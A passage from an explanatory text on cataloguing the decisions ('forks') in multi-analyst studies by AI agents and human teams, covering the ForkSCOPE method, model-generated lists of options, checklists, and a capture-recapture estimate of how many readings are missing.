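In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) build the list from completed work instead. They mapped the decisions in 223 analyses of the football data on referees and red cards, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. Their program extracts each decision from the code, merges decisions that do the same thing into options, and groups competing options into forks. From 3,946 decisions, it produced 777 options and 317 forks.

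The program treats two options as competing if a competent analyst could not do both in the same script. In the log-file step, this test would put the 30-day and 90-day cutoffs in one fork, because the agent has to choose between them. The agent can both compress the logs and email a list of them, so those options would go in different forks.

Most of the 317 forks appeared in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues call a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and its effective number of options, calculated from squared shares, was above 1.5. Seventeen forks met both criteria.

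The program reads code because written reports leave too much out. The reports alone revealed only about 64% of the AI agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'. An operator who lists readings from agents' closing messages would probably miss many too.

ForkSCOPE can find choices that nobody thought to list. Bertran and colleagues, who produced the AI analyses, had sorted the agents' decisions with a codebook they wrote. ForkSCOPE recovered at least 91% of the codebook's 11 decision points, and 60% of the most common decision points in its map had no counterpart in the codebook. However, it can't find an option that none of the analyses used. If all 223 analyses had shared a default, the map would show no fork at that point.

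### How a list can go wrong

A list made in advance can leave out readings too. Gao and Xiao had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a second company, repeat the whole assessment of the ten studies. It agreed with the original on 66% of the options that both listed. For one study, the original assessment treated controlling for a trend as essential, but GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed it. The published conclusion was supported by 10% of the analyses with that control and 46% of those without it. Gao and Xiao recommend combining proposals from several models.

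A checklist can also reduce omissions. Downes and colleagues scored the descriptions of 28 published simulations against a fixed list of details needed to rebuild them. They counted each detail that a description didn't fully settle as an open choice, and found 705, or about 25 per paper. After the fifteenth paper, new kinds of choice became rare. One person did all the scoring, so the counts are rough. A checklist for plan steps might cover the target, the cutoff, the destination, and what happens to the originals. But the gaps in Bertran and colleagues' codebook suggest that no such list will be complete.

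Conversely, a model asked for possible readings may invent some that don't fit. Of the 1,857 options in Gao and Xiao's ten studies, the screening agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid, so counting only the valid ones would roughly halve the total. The ratings are also open to dispute. In one study, the original assessment found that none of the 180 valid analyses supported the published conclusion, while a second model's assessment, which favored a different significance test, put the figure at 38%. For a plan step, the person who approves the plan should decide the questionable cases, because whether "archive" covers a plain copy depends on what that person meant to allow.

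The number of forks also varied, from 281 to 317, when Balaji and colleagues repeated the grouping on identical input. But all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again in a second full build. Human reviewers found that some forks combined separate choices, such as which variables to include and how to transform them. An operator can rely on such a list to show that a choice exists, but should be wary of using its length to measure latitude.

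Two independent lists allow a rough check on how much is missing. Suppose one model lists $n_1$ valid readings and another lists $n_2$, with $m$ in common. If the lists are independent and every reading is equally easy to think of, the second model should list the same share of the first model's readings as of all $N$ readings, so $m/n_1 \approx n_2/N$ and

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. With lists of 8 and 6 readings and 4 in common, the estimate is 12. The two lists together contain 10, so about two readings are probably missing. If both models tend to produce the same readings, the overlap $m$ is too large and the estimate too low. Like the Good–Turing estimates for runs, the formula can't account for a reading that neither model would ever produce.
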